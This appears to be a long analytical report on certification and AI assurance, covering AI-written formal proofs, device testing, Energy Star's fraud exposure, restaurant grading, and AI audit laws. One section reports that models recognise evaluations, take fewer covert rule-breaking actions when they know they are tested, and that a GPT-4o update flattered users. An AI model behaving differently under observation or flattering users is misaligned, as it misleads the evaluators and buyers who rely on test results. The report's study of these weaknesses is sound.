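The experiment also shows that software could have checked part of each label. Apple had every app and could have recorded its traffic before approving it. Other parts are harder to check. A traffic test can detect that an app sends a user's location to a company's server, but it can't show whether the company later uses the location for advertising. Software that fills in the form for a developer would save time but wouldn't make the label more accurate unless it also examined the app.

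### Proofs that cover every input

AI safety claims range from some that are as easy to check as control of an internet domain to others that nobody knows how to check properly. Claims about the ordinary software around a model are among the easiest, because software can sometimes prove them. In formal verification, someone writes a property of a program as a mathematical statement, called a specification, and proves that the program always satisfies it. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms every step.

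Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are components that programmers build into their own software. Anthropic did this with Theorem, a formal verification company. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

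The proofs concern 239 small test programs that feed data into these libraries. Developers already used these programs for fuzzing, which means trying huge numbers of partly random inputs to see what breaks. For each program, Claude proved that the compiled version exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could only try a tiny fraction of those inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

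The guarantee assumes that the program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on Linux and a RISC-V processor as the researchers modelled them. In some cases Claude patched a bug first, so the proof applies only to the patched version. Most importantly, a library could still crash when another program uses it differently, and one that never crashes could still return wrong answers or reveal a password.

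Many buyers also use a different kind of processor. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Zellic and V12 have published what they believe is the first proof of this kind for a complete x86 program on Linux, so this gap may soon close.

A buyer doesn't have to trust Claude or Anthropic to believe the narrow claim. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, and Anthropic has published some of them for others to check, along with specifications that it failed to prove. If an AI model wrote a plausible but false proof, Rocq would reject it unless the checker had a bug.

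### One proof and its many readers

In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. They put the length of the proof at more than three million lines, while other accounts say more than six million.

There was too much for anyone to read, but the process did not require it. In *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, Schneier (2026) quotes DeepMind's description of how it worked. Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents then wrote the proofs and flagged 1% of the code for people to review again, while the proof checker, Lean, checked the rest.

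The researchers also tried the method on older versions of Signal with known flaws. It identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. Evaluators of AI models rarely report a check like this.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that DeepMind's proof covered a test program for one-to-one messages, not the whole of Signal's library. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) adds that the proof left out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and attacks that extract secrets from clues such as timing. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the researchers didn't examine its software. A news report quoted by Schneier called the work further validation of the cryptography that protects messages on platforms like WhatsApp. That describes the protocol fairly, but a WhatsApp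 user could easily conclude that someone had verified the app.

Someone also has to choose what to prove. Suppose a developer proves that a program always returns a list of names in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet that specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the right specification and assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts, but the empty-list example supports their argument.

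Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries that the phrase "formally verified" alone has become weaker evidence that anyone proved something useful, even though each proof is as valid as ever. People used to assume that researchers who called a program verified had proved something nontrivial, because the work was demanding, their reputations depended on it, and other experts reviewed the results and built on them. By Keles's rough guess, AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and reviewers can't keep up. Keles wants developers to state which properties of which program they have proved and what the proof assumes.

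### Automated tests of devices

Most claims about products are too messy for a proof, but software can test many of them. In *CERTIoT-6G*, Lempesis, Palmese and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests internet-connected devices as they operate on a mobile network. It watches a device's traffic for unencrypted or personal data, then attacks the device by guessing passwords, replaying old commands and flooding it with messages. Each test gives a pass or fail linked to particular requirements in European rules.

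They tried it on a camera, a smart light and an environmental sensor. All three sent some data unencrypted. The camera also sent personal data, and the light obeyed recorded on/off commands that an attacker replayed. The sensor did best, passing six of its seven tests. None of the devices would have earned a certificate that required passing every test.

Lempesis and colleagues estimate that automation can cut the time to a compliance decision from months to under 48 hours. They tested only three devices and issued no certificates, and they are affiliated with the company whose platform runs the tests. But they report that part of the test suite finishes in under two minutes. If so, a certifier could repeat those tests after every software update instead of relying on a certificate from the product's launch, which might be years out of date.

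Automation also leaves gaps. The paper cites earlier research that found common security tools could automate 52–70% of 56 tests for network attacks in a European standard. In the new system, experts still had to design each test and decide what counted as a failure. A tester who watches a device's traffic too briefly may also miss what it sends later. A buyer who hears that a camera "passed automated security testing" would need to know which tests it passed and how long the tester watched its traffic.

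### Guarantees about a model's answers

Researchers can also prove a few things about AI models themselves. One kind of proof, called certified robustness, deals with attackers who make tiny changes to an image so that a model misidentifies it. In a common method, software adds random noise to the image many times and counts the model's answers. It can then guarantee, with high confidence, that the most frequent answer won't change if an attacker alters the image by less than a distance

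$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_1$ is a cautious estimate of how often the top answer comes up, $p_2$ is a cautious estimate for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, $p_1$ at 90% and $p_2$ at 10%, the distance is 0.64. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, an attacker could then alter every value by 0.01 without changing the answer.

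The answer may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model giving the same answer to every image could receive a guarantee for all of them. An image already altered by an attacker can receive one too, so the guarantee doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. They worry that the word "certified" might lead a company to neglect its other defences, and they say today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". The mathematics is correct, but the buyer probably wanted to know whether the model would identify the image correctly.

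### Tests of how a model behaves

Buyers of chatbots and AI agents mostly want to know whether the system will behave well with real users. Nobody can yet write "doesn't deceive people" as a specification for a proof checker, so evaluators test a sample of situations and hope the results apply to other situations. This can go wrong in three common ways.

First, test questions leak into training. Models learn from web text that may include published tests, and developers may also train on the questions deliberately. Suppose an unsafe model answers one harmful prompt in 100, an acceptable model answers one in 10,000, and a certificate requires a model to answer none of 520 harmful prompts. The unsafe model has about a 0.5% chance of passing and the acceptable model about 95%, so the acceptable model is about 177 times as likely to pass. Now suppose both models have learned to refuse 90% of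 the test prompts but behave as before on everything else. The unsafe model's chance of passing rises to about 59%, and the acceptable model is only about 1.7 times as likely to pass. Rerunning the test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the score would be much the same.

Models may also act differently when they detect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Recognizing a test can change what a model does. In experiments by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research (2025), models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more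 aware of being tested. A good result may therefore partly reflect how artificial the test looked, a problem that doesn't arise when an engineer measures soot from a chimney in Gujarat.

The third problem is that developers update their models, often under the same product name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI said that its tests before the release had generally looked good but had not specifically checked for flattery. An attestation for the earlier version would not have revealed this problem in the new one, and neither would rerunning the same tests.

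Automation helps with these problems to different degrees. It makes tests easy to rerun after an update, much as Let's Encrypt's software makes it practical to renew certificates every few months. Software can write new questions for each evaluation, which makes leaked questions less damaging, though a developer could use similar software to generate similar questions and train a model on them. Software can also base tests on real conversations so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests, but evaluators can't be sure that a model hasn't recognised them.

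### Which AI claims could gain information

Automation should make an AI safety claim more informative when software can examine the system itself and the claim stays close to what the software examined. The claim becomes less informative when the software only describes the system, or when buyers read a narrow result as a broad one.

| Claim | What software can check | What a buyer may take it to mean | Likely effect of automation |
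|---|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the version the evaluator tested | Whether the hashes of the two versions match | The model is safe | Gain |
| An AI agent's network controls block every address not on a list | A proof about the controls, if the specification is right | The agent can do no harm | Gain |
| This version scored 98% on an outside evaluator's unpublished test | Whether a rerun gives a similar score | The model rarely misbehaves | Gain while the questions stay secret |
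| This version scored 98% on a published test | Whether a rerun gives a similar score | The model rarely misbehaves | Loss if the questions leak into training |
| The developer has assessed and reduced the risks | Whether the documents cover the required topics | The remaining risks are small | Loss, unless someone checks the work |

The last row includes most self-declarations, along with the written policies behind a management system certificate.

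Checking even the claims in the first two rows requires access to the model. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't compute its hash, so the developer would have to let an evaluator or a cloud provider do it. The comparison would then show whether the evaluator had tested the right model, which matters when developers update models often. It wouldn't show whether the tests had found the model's dangerous behaviour, which would still depend on the evaluator.

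## Certification designs that kept telling good from bad

A certificate's reliability depends on access to the product, and also on who tests it, whether anyone retests it after approval, how many grades the scheme awards, and what makes a product lose its grade. Few schemes have published enough to show how much these design choices matter. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, is one of the best documented because investigators tested it under one design before it switched to another.

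### Energy Star when manufacturers certified themselves

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 with computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined in 1996. By 2009 the label covered over 40,000 models from more than 2,400 manufacturers. For most product types, manufacturers reported their own efficiency figures, and nobody checked them before the label went on.

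GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators tried to cheat the program by inventing four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the label before any of their products had been approved. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

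Energy Star approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an air cleaner pictured on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. The fake manufacturers claimed that three of their products were at least 20% more efficient than anything similar on Energy Star's list. Officials questioned only one of these claims, for a dehumidifier, and accepted an email confirming the figure. Real companies then asked to buy products from two of the fake manufacturers.

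Four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an outside body. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the laboratory named in the application told them it had never tested the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. But they approved the air cleaner without contacting the laboratory whose safety standard it supposedly met, and they never decided on a string of decorative lights. Energy Star rejected none of the 16 products that needed no outside confirmation. The numbers are small, but they suggest that requiring an outside test helps only if someone checks with the laboratory.

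### How much automated approval was to blame

Automated approval explains how the alarm clock got certified, but not how most of the other fakes did. Makers of home electronics and office equipment could submit products through an online tool, and a person reviewed the submission only if unusual figures triggered a warning. The clock's efficiency figures were plausible, so EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read its description. A fake printer also got approved through this tool without the product literature that Energy Star required.

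Other manufacturers emailed a form to the contractors who ran the programme. A fake refrigerator, dishwasher and clothes washer won approval this way within about a day. The fastest approval took 30 minutes, for a computer monitor, and GAO says that it too came after a form was submitted. The printer took a month in the automated tool. GAO doesn't say how many products were submitted by each route, so we can't compare the routes' pass rates.

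The people and the software both had access only to what the manufacturer had written. A modern language model would presumably flag a petrol-powered alarm clock but fail to detect that an ordinary-looking refrigerator doesn't exist.

### Why the label was still informative

A few months before GAO's report, a test of real products had much better results. Inspectors bought two units each of 60 labelled models of DVD products, monitors and printers for EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009). A government laboratory found that 118 of the 120 units met the standard, and the two that failed were the same model of printer. The certification system approved a petrol-powered alarm clock in GAO's test, but it let hardly any bad products through in these three categories.

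The likely reason is that real manufacturers had reputations to protect and competitors who sometimes tested their products and reported the results. After competitors complained about how LG had tested certain refrigerators, DOE ordered LG to remove the label from some of them, although DOE and LG were still in court over the test methods when GAO published its report. A company that consists of a website and a mailbox has no reputation to protect and no competitors watching it. Self-certification worked tolerably well because few such companies applied. Software that can write a website and a technical file in an afternoon makes it easier to start one.

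The inspectors also bought two units each of 15 models without the label, and 18 of those 30 units met the standard too. The share was 80% for monitors, 60% for DVD products and 40% for printers. A compliance rate of 98% therefore exaggerates how much a buyer learned from the label. If half the products on the market had labels and the inspectors' results held for all of them, a product picked at random would have had a 79% chance of meeting the standard, and a labelled one 98%. On average, checking for the label would have given a buyer 0.19 bits of information, out of the 0.74 bits that a perfect label could have supplied. Fifteen models are too few for a precise estimate, but most certification schemes never test uncertified products.

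### Accredited laboratories and repeat tests

The agencies reacted within weeks. In *U.S. EPA, DOE Announce Changes to Bolster ENERGY STAR Program* (2010), EPA and DOE announced that manufacturers now had to submit complete laboratory reports, that EPA staff would review every application individually, and that new partners could not download the label until EPA had approved one of their products. From the end of the year, every product would need test results from an accredited laboratory. The agencies had stopped automated approvals by 10 April, according to Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* (2010).

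Since the start of 2011, an independent certifier has also had to approve each product. Submissions continued under the new system, and GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that EPA had received about 10,000 new ones by May of that year. But some manufacturers complained about the cost of certification and said they might enter fewer products. If those products were efficient, a missing label would become a weaker sign of inefficiency.

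More than twenty certifiers and 500 laboratories now take part in Energy Star, according to its website, so a manufacturer could try one certifier after another. The program makes this harder to hide by requiring certifiers to tell EPA which products they found ineligible, as well as which they approved.

Certifiers must also retest a share of the certified models every year. They obtain the products themselves and send them to a recognised laboratory, at the manufacturers' expense. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) explains that certifiers choose at least half of the models at random. The rest can be models that failed before, sell in large numbers or have attracted a complaint. A manufacturer can also ask for a test of a competitor's product. DOE pays for further tests of products it has reason to suspect.

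In 2012, 93% of the retested products complied, according to Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013). EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports 94% for 2023, when certifiers retested 1,218 models. Both rates are lower than the 98% that inspectors found before the reforms, but that doesn't mean the reforms made compliance worse, because the inspectors tested three kinds of product, while the retests cover dozens and deliberately include suspicious ones. The retests also leave out unlabelled products, so we can't tell from them how much a buyer learns from the label today.

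The average also combines very different failure rates for different products. EPA disqualified 74 models in 2023, and 45 of them were lamps, light fittings or decorative lights, although only 132 of the models tested that year were lighting products. That is a failure rate of about 34% for lighting and 3% for everything else, though the comparison is rough because some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year. Still, the label was evidently far more reliable for refrigerators than for lamps.

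Energy Star had more than 45,000 certified products at the end of 2013 (ENERGY STAR, 2014), so about a thousand retests a year would cover only 2% or 3% of them. If each model has a 3% chance of a retest in any year, a manufacturer that lies about one model will probably get away with it for years, but one that lies about 100 models has a 95% chance of at least one retest within a year. Random checks therefore discourage large manufacturers much more than small ones.

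Nobody knows how many of the 20 fakes would get through the new system, because GAO's follow-up relied on documents and interviews and did not submit new fakes. But a manufacturer with no product would now have to forge a report from a recognised laboratory or find a laboratory willing to lie, and either would be harder than filling in a form.

### How a product loses the label

A manufacturer can dispute a failed test before EPA disqualifies the product. EPA publishes a list of disqualified products and searches online every year for any that still carry the logo. Manufacturers must also report what they have done to control the disqualified products.

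One rule uses a bulb's failure as evidence about other bulbs from the same factory, which often supplies several brands. From 2013, when a compact fluorescent bulb failed, the brand had to pay for tests of other bulbs from that factory and show that the factory had improved its quality control. The ENERGY STAR archive reports that the disqualification rate for these bulbs then "decreased meaningfully". But there was no comparison group, and shops were beginning to replace these bulbs with LEDs, so the rate may have fallen because the worst factories left the market.

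AI developers often build products on another company's model, so the same rule could apply to them. If one certified chatbot failed a retest because of a fault in the underlying model, a certifier would have good reason to retest every other chatbot built on that model.

### A standard that has stopped moving

Energy Star has only one pass mark, so the label can't show which of two certified products is better. In the inspectors' tests, two unlabelled DVD units used less electricity on standby than 38 of the 40 labelled ones. In 2011 EPA began a pilot that recognised the most efficient products within each category, and 78 models had qualified by August. Many of the companies GAO interviewed feared this would devalue the ordinary label by creating two classes of product. It might well have, but buyers who wanted the most efficient product would have learned more.

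A single pass mark also has to rise as products improve. EPA typically sets it so that about a quarter of products qualify. For many categories, it reviews the standard once half of the products sold meet it. For household appliances, it does so every three years or once about 35% of those sold meet the standard. The EU has a similar rule for rescaling its energy label. At the end of 2024, EPA retired the standards for most lighting because efficient lighting had become normal.

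These reviews have since stopped. The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA has not updated any specifications since early 2025, when news emerged that it planned to eliminate the programme. Energy Star survived, and Congress set aside at least $33 million for EPA to run it in the 2026 financial year. But on 3 March 2026 the two agencies agreed to move its management to DOE, and EPA expects the transfer to finish by July 2027 (*ENERGY STAR*, 2026). Some of the agreements behind the testing system are with EPA alone and will need changing. If products keep improving while the standards stay the same, the label will inflate as the EU energy label did.

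### Restaurant grades in three places

Restaurant hygiene grades show how much the details of a design matter, because several American governments tried nearly the same idea. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card with the result of their latest inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. County employees inspected restaurants without warning, as they had for years before the cards existed.

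Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurant inspection scores rose after the grade cards appeared in Los Angeles. Diners also seemed to use the cards, as revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%, which made them the standard example of a label that both informs buyers and improves products.

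Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and reached a much less favorable conclusion. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A. If 99% of restaurants have the same grade, the grade carries at most 0.08 bits of information. Grades varied more in New York, which introduced them in 2010, but a restaurant's score was a poor predictor of how clean inspectors would find it the next time. Ho found no clear reduction in food-related illness there.

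Timing explains part of the difference. Jin and Leslie studied the first year of the Los Angeles cards, when many restaurants still fell short of an A. San Diego had been grading for decades, long enough for restaurants to learn what earned an A and for inspectors to get used to awarding it. Los Angeles soon developed a similar problem, as scores began to cluster at 90, the lowest score that earned an A.

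New York's problem was inconsistency. If a restaurant missed an A at its first inspection, the city inspected it again before giving it a grade. This gave the owner a chance to clean up, but it also gave a dirty restaurant a second chance at a lenient inspector. Suppose a clean restaurant has an 80% chance of an A at each inspection and a dirty one has a 30% chance. After one inspection, the clean restaurant is 2.7 times as likely to have an A. If both can try twice and neither changes anything, their chances rise to 96% and 51%, and the ratio drops to 1.9. Ho points out that the extra visits also took inspectors away from more dangerous kitchens.

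More consistent inspections are possible. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Ho reports an experiment in King County, which includes Seattle, where randomly chosen inspectors spent part of their time visiting restaurants in pairs. The paired inspectors disagreed on how to apply the rules about 60% of the time, and they discussed their disagreements in weekly training sessions. They then recorded 17–19% more violations than other inspectors, and their results varied less from one inspector to another.

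The evidence that grade cards worked in Los Angeles has also weakened. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the 20% reduction in hospital admissions does not hold up with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards appeared, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It fell just as much in southern counties that had not changed their grading.

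The findings that scores rose and revenue shifted still hold, but neither proves that the cards showed diners which kitchens were safer. Inspectors knew that a grade now depended on the scores they gave, and the revenue figures measure what diners believed. The hospital data were the only evidence from outside the scheme. The contrast between Los Angeles and the other two cities is therefore weaker than it once looked, although the evidence that San Diego and New York had poorly designed grades is unaffected.

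### A questionnaire or a hands-on test

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, offers two certificates that cover the same five basic protections against common attacks: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection, and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, a senior manager signs it, and an assessor reads the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also scans the company's systems and tests a sample of its computers. Both certificates expire after a year.

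The two Cyber Essentials levels use the same standard but differ in who does the testing, so comparing their insurance claims should show how much the testing adds. The British government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials protections in place make 92% fewer insurance claims, but that figure doesn't separate the two levels, so it can't show whether the hands-on test is worth the extra money.

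It also doesn't show that the protections prevented the claims, because careful companies are more likely to apply. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones a 10% chance, and certification changes neither. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of the others are, 1.9% of certified companies and 8.2% of the others will make a claim. Certified companies would then make 77% fewer claims even though certification prevented none.

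This is less of a problem for a buyer than for a government that wants to know whether the protections work. A buyer choosing between two suppliers wants to know which is safer and may not care whether the certificate made it so. But the certificate is useful to the buyer only if it adds to what they could already see. If certified companies are mostly small, for instance, they might make fewer claims because they are less tempting targets, and a buyer can see a company's size without a certificate.

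The 92% figure also comes from companies that applied under past conditions. If a language model can complete the questionnaire convincingly for a company that has none of the protections, more careless companies may apply, and insurers will notice only when the claims arrive. The hands-on test should hold up better, because it checks the computers themselves for problems such as missing security updates. Software can also make the scan cheaper, which would allow assessors to test every computer instead of a sample. Insurers could find out whether the gap between the two levels is growing by publishing claims separately for each level, along with the companies' size and industry.

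### Who writes the rules

A buyer who can't find out how a scheme tests may still know who runs it. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2020), in *The institutional design of ecolabels*, examined whether this is a useful clue. They could assess the rules of 189 of the 352 eco-labels in OECD countries, which are mostly rich nations. They summarise the results in LSE Business Review's *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?* (2018).

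Labels run by environmental groups and standards organisations had the strongest rules, industry labels had the weakest, and government labels came in between. Environmental groups and standards organisations required outside audits more often than industry or government did. Their labels were also more likely than industry labels to require outside certification and continuing environmental improvement, and more likely than government labels to require a report on how a company had corrected its failures. Industry labels were more likely to require companies to collect environmental data, but a company can collect data without improving anything.

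The researchers suggest that independent sponsors depend on their credibility to survive, while industry associations want to promote their members' products cheaply. Governments want strong standards, but people judge their labels by how many companies use them. Energy Star fits this explanation. According to GAO, EPA's inspectors concluded in 2010 that the programme had tried to maximise the number of qualifying products at the expense of energy efficiency.

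*Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods* (Benkeser, Matisoff and colleagues, 2018) compared the requirements of 51 agricultural labels and found the same weakness in industry labels. But both studies examined written rules, not products. The 163 labels that Darnall and colleagues could not assess may also differ from the rest, since sponsors of labels with weak rules have less reason to publish them. And the sponsor is a poor guide to how strict a scheme is if the scheme changes over time. Energy Star had the same government sponsors before and after 2010, when its checks became far stricter.

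### Which features cheap software strengthens

The evidence is strongest where someone measured the product independently of the certifier, as researchers did with factory emissions in Gujarat. It is weakest on how certificates are lost, because the schemes described here either changed their penalties along with other rules or had no basis for comparison. None of these cases involves AI systems, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on how each feature works.

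| Feature | Evidence that it helps | Where the evidence is thin | Effect of cheap software |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body tests the product before approval | Energy Star rejected two fakes that lacked a genuine outside test, and none of the 16 that needed no outside confirmation | Only four fakes needed outside confirmation, and one of them got through | Strengthens it if the software tests the product; weakens it if the certifier only reads reports |
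| The applicant doesn't choose or pay the auditor | Gujarat's auditors reported far more truthfully | Researchers tested this together with re-checks and fixed fees | Little direct effect |
| Someone retests products after approval | Energy Star's retests led to 74 disqualifications in 2023; re-checks were part of the Gujarat reform | No unlabelled products in the retests, and no repeat of GAO's experiment | Strengthens it, because each retest costs less |
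| Different inspectors reach the same result | Paired inspections in King County made results more consistent | One county, and no data on illness | Strengthens it if every certifier runs the same test |
| Several grades instead of one | Labelled DVD products varied widely, which a single pass mark hid | San Diego had several grades and still gave nearly everyone an A | Weakens it if software helps applicants reach the top grade without improving |
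| The pass mark rises as products improve | The EU energy label became crowded at the top when its thresholds stood still | Nobody has compared similar schemes with and without regular reviews | Makes it more necessary, because applicants can adapt to a fixed test faster |
| A failure leads to public disqualification and tests of related products | Failures among fluorescent bulbs fell after EPA tightened its rules | No comparison group | Strengthens detection, but makes it easier to return under a new company name |
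| Certificates expire | Cyber Essentials certificates last a year, and holders make fewer insurance claims | Nothing separates the effect of expiry from that of who applies | Strengthens it if renewal includes a new test; weakens it if renewal means another questionnaire |
| An independent body sponsors the scheme | Such eco-labels have stricter written rules | No measurements of the products | Little direct effect |

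## How current AI assurance schemes compare with those designs

Buyers of AI can already ask for attestations under several schemes, and governments are adding more. Some schemes test the AI system, some examine the developer's procedures, and some only score a questionnaire. Schemes that rely on documents could lose the most informational value when automated tools make those documents easy to produce.

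### ISO/IEC 42001 and scored questionnaires

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that KPMG obtained covers how an organisation governs its AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. The organisation chooses and pays its certifier. Auditors read policies, interview staff and look at a sample of records, then return every year for a shorter audit. After three years, the organisation needs another full audit. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the organisation does not correct serious faults.

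ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets rules for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It should help accreditation bodies keep out certifiers that don't understand it. But applicants still choose and pay their own certifier, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

Software can write every policy the standard calls for, but it can't answer an auditor's interview questions on behalf of staff. If an auditor asks an engineer to show the latest risk assessment and explain what the team changed because of it, a company that only bought documents may have no good answer. How much informational value the certificate keeps will therefore depend on how much of the audit consists of such questions.

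The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has automated the checking too. A company describes its own controls in a standard questionnaire, and a language model scores the answers. Companies that score too low get feedback and can revise their answers. The process is quick and treats every company alike, and a buyer can hold a supplier to its written answers in a contract dispute. But a company without the controls can use another model to revise its answers until they pass.

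### Quarterly tests of AI agents

AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents that KPMG's American firm obtained, comes much closer to testing the product. The applicant pays here too, but the agent must withstand simulated attacks to earn the certificate, which lasts a year. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the new joint offering pairs the certificate with a SOC 2 examination of the company's controls and includes quarterly retesting of the agent. Bramwell reports that the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

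Quarterly retesting matters because developers update agents often. Suppose an update makes a certified agent unsafe at some random moment, and the next test always catches it. Buyers would rely on an outdated certificate for six months on average if the tests were annual, but for six weeks if they were quarterly. If each test caught the problem only half the time, the averages would be 18 months and four and a half months. Without automation, testing this often would probably cost too much for most applicants.

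The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is behind AIUC-1, also arranges insurance for certified agents. If its insurers have to pay when an agent fails, then unlike an ordinary certifier, they have a reason to want strict tests. The SOC 2 half of the package has no such protection. The company being examined still hires the accountant, who can still sign a templated report. A buyer who receives both documents should therefore probably give more weight to the AIUC-1 test results.

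### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on self-assessment for most of the uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The provider tests its own system, writes the technical documentation and declares that the system complies. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The provider chooses and pays the outside body, whose certificates last up to four or five years. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

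These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider that advertises its conformity today is therefore claiming to meet rules that no authority enforces yet.

When the duties begin, the self-assessed part will be among the schemes most exposed to paperwork that takes little effort to produce. Marino and colleagues' experiment with fictional systems used this kind of documentation. Regulators can demand the file and penalise a false declaration, which gives a provider something to lose. But a regulator who reads only the file will face the same difficulty as the legal readers in that experiment.

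### California approves the verifiers

Several American states have begun to address who may check AI systems. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a form of accreditation called independent verification organisation status, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

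The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author. But a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply, what they must show and how they can lose their status. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

A verifier may take payment from the developer at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but not the pressure to keep a client happy, as in Gujarat before the reform. But the law requires the agency to consider whether a verifier is free of the developer's control and how it manages conflicts of interest. When writing procedures for ending a verifier's status, the agency must also consider misleading audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

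An applicant for verifier status proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have set up a state commission to write two levels of standard, one for minimum compliance and a tougher one for advanced safety. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels. Unless the agency's criteria set a common standard, two approved verifiers could apply quite different tests, and a buyer would have to read both methods to know which was stricter.

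The law also defines an AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could be thorough without measuring how often the model does something dangerous.

The other bill, AB 1405, covers auditors more broadly. It requires a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from conducting these audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CalMatters reports that auditors will pay an annual fee and that people will be able to report misconduct through the register. Such misconduct reports could have helped in the Delve case, where clients knew things about their own audits that no buyer could see.

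### Connecticut gives the verifier something to lose

Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a smaller pilot that goes further in some ways. The bill has become Public Act 26-100, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to verify AI models, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). The provisions take effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

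Each organisation must name the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk for each, and propose measurable targets. It must also reassess a model after any material change, including to the training data or intended use. This comes closer to testing the product than California's audit of controls does. But a verifier that proposes its own definition of acceptable risk can propose one that is easy to meet, so the scheme's rigour depends heavily on how critically the department reads applications.

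The state can revoke a verifier's approval if a verified model causes harm that the programme was meant to prevent and that harm exposes a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. Suppose a verifier earns $100,000 a year from each client, and passing an unsafe model carries a 10% chance of losing its approval. With 20 clients, it would lose an average of $200,000 of a year's income by passing the model to keep one $100,000 client, so it should refuse. With five clients, the average loss would be only $50,000, so it would gain by passing the model. The threat also weakens as the pilot nears its end, because the verifier has less future income to lose.

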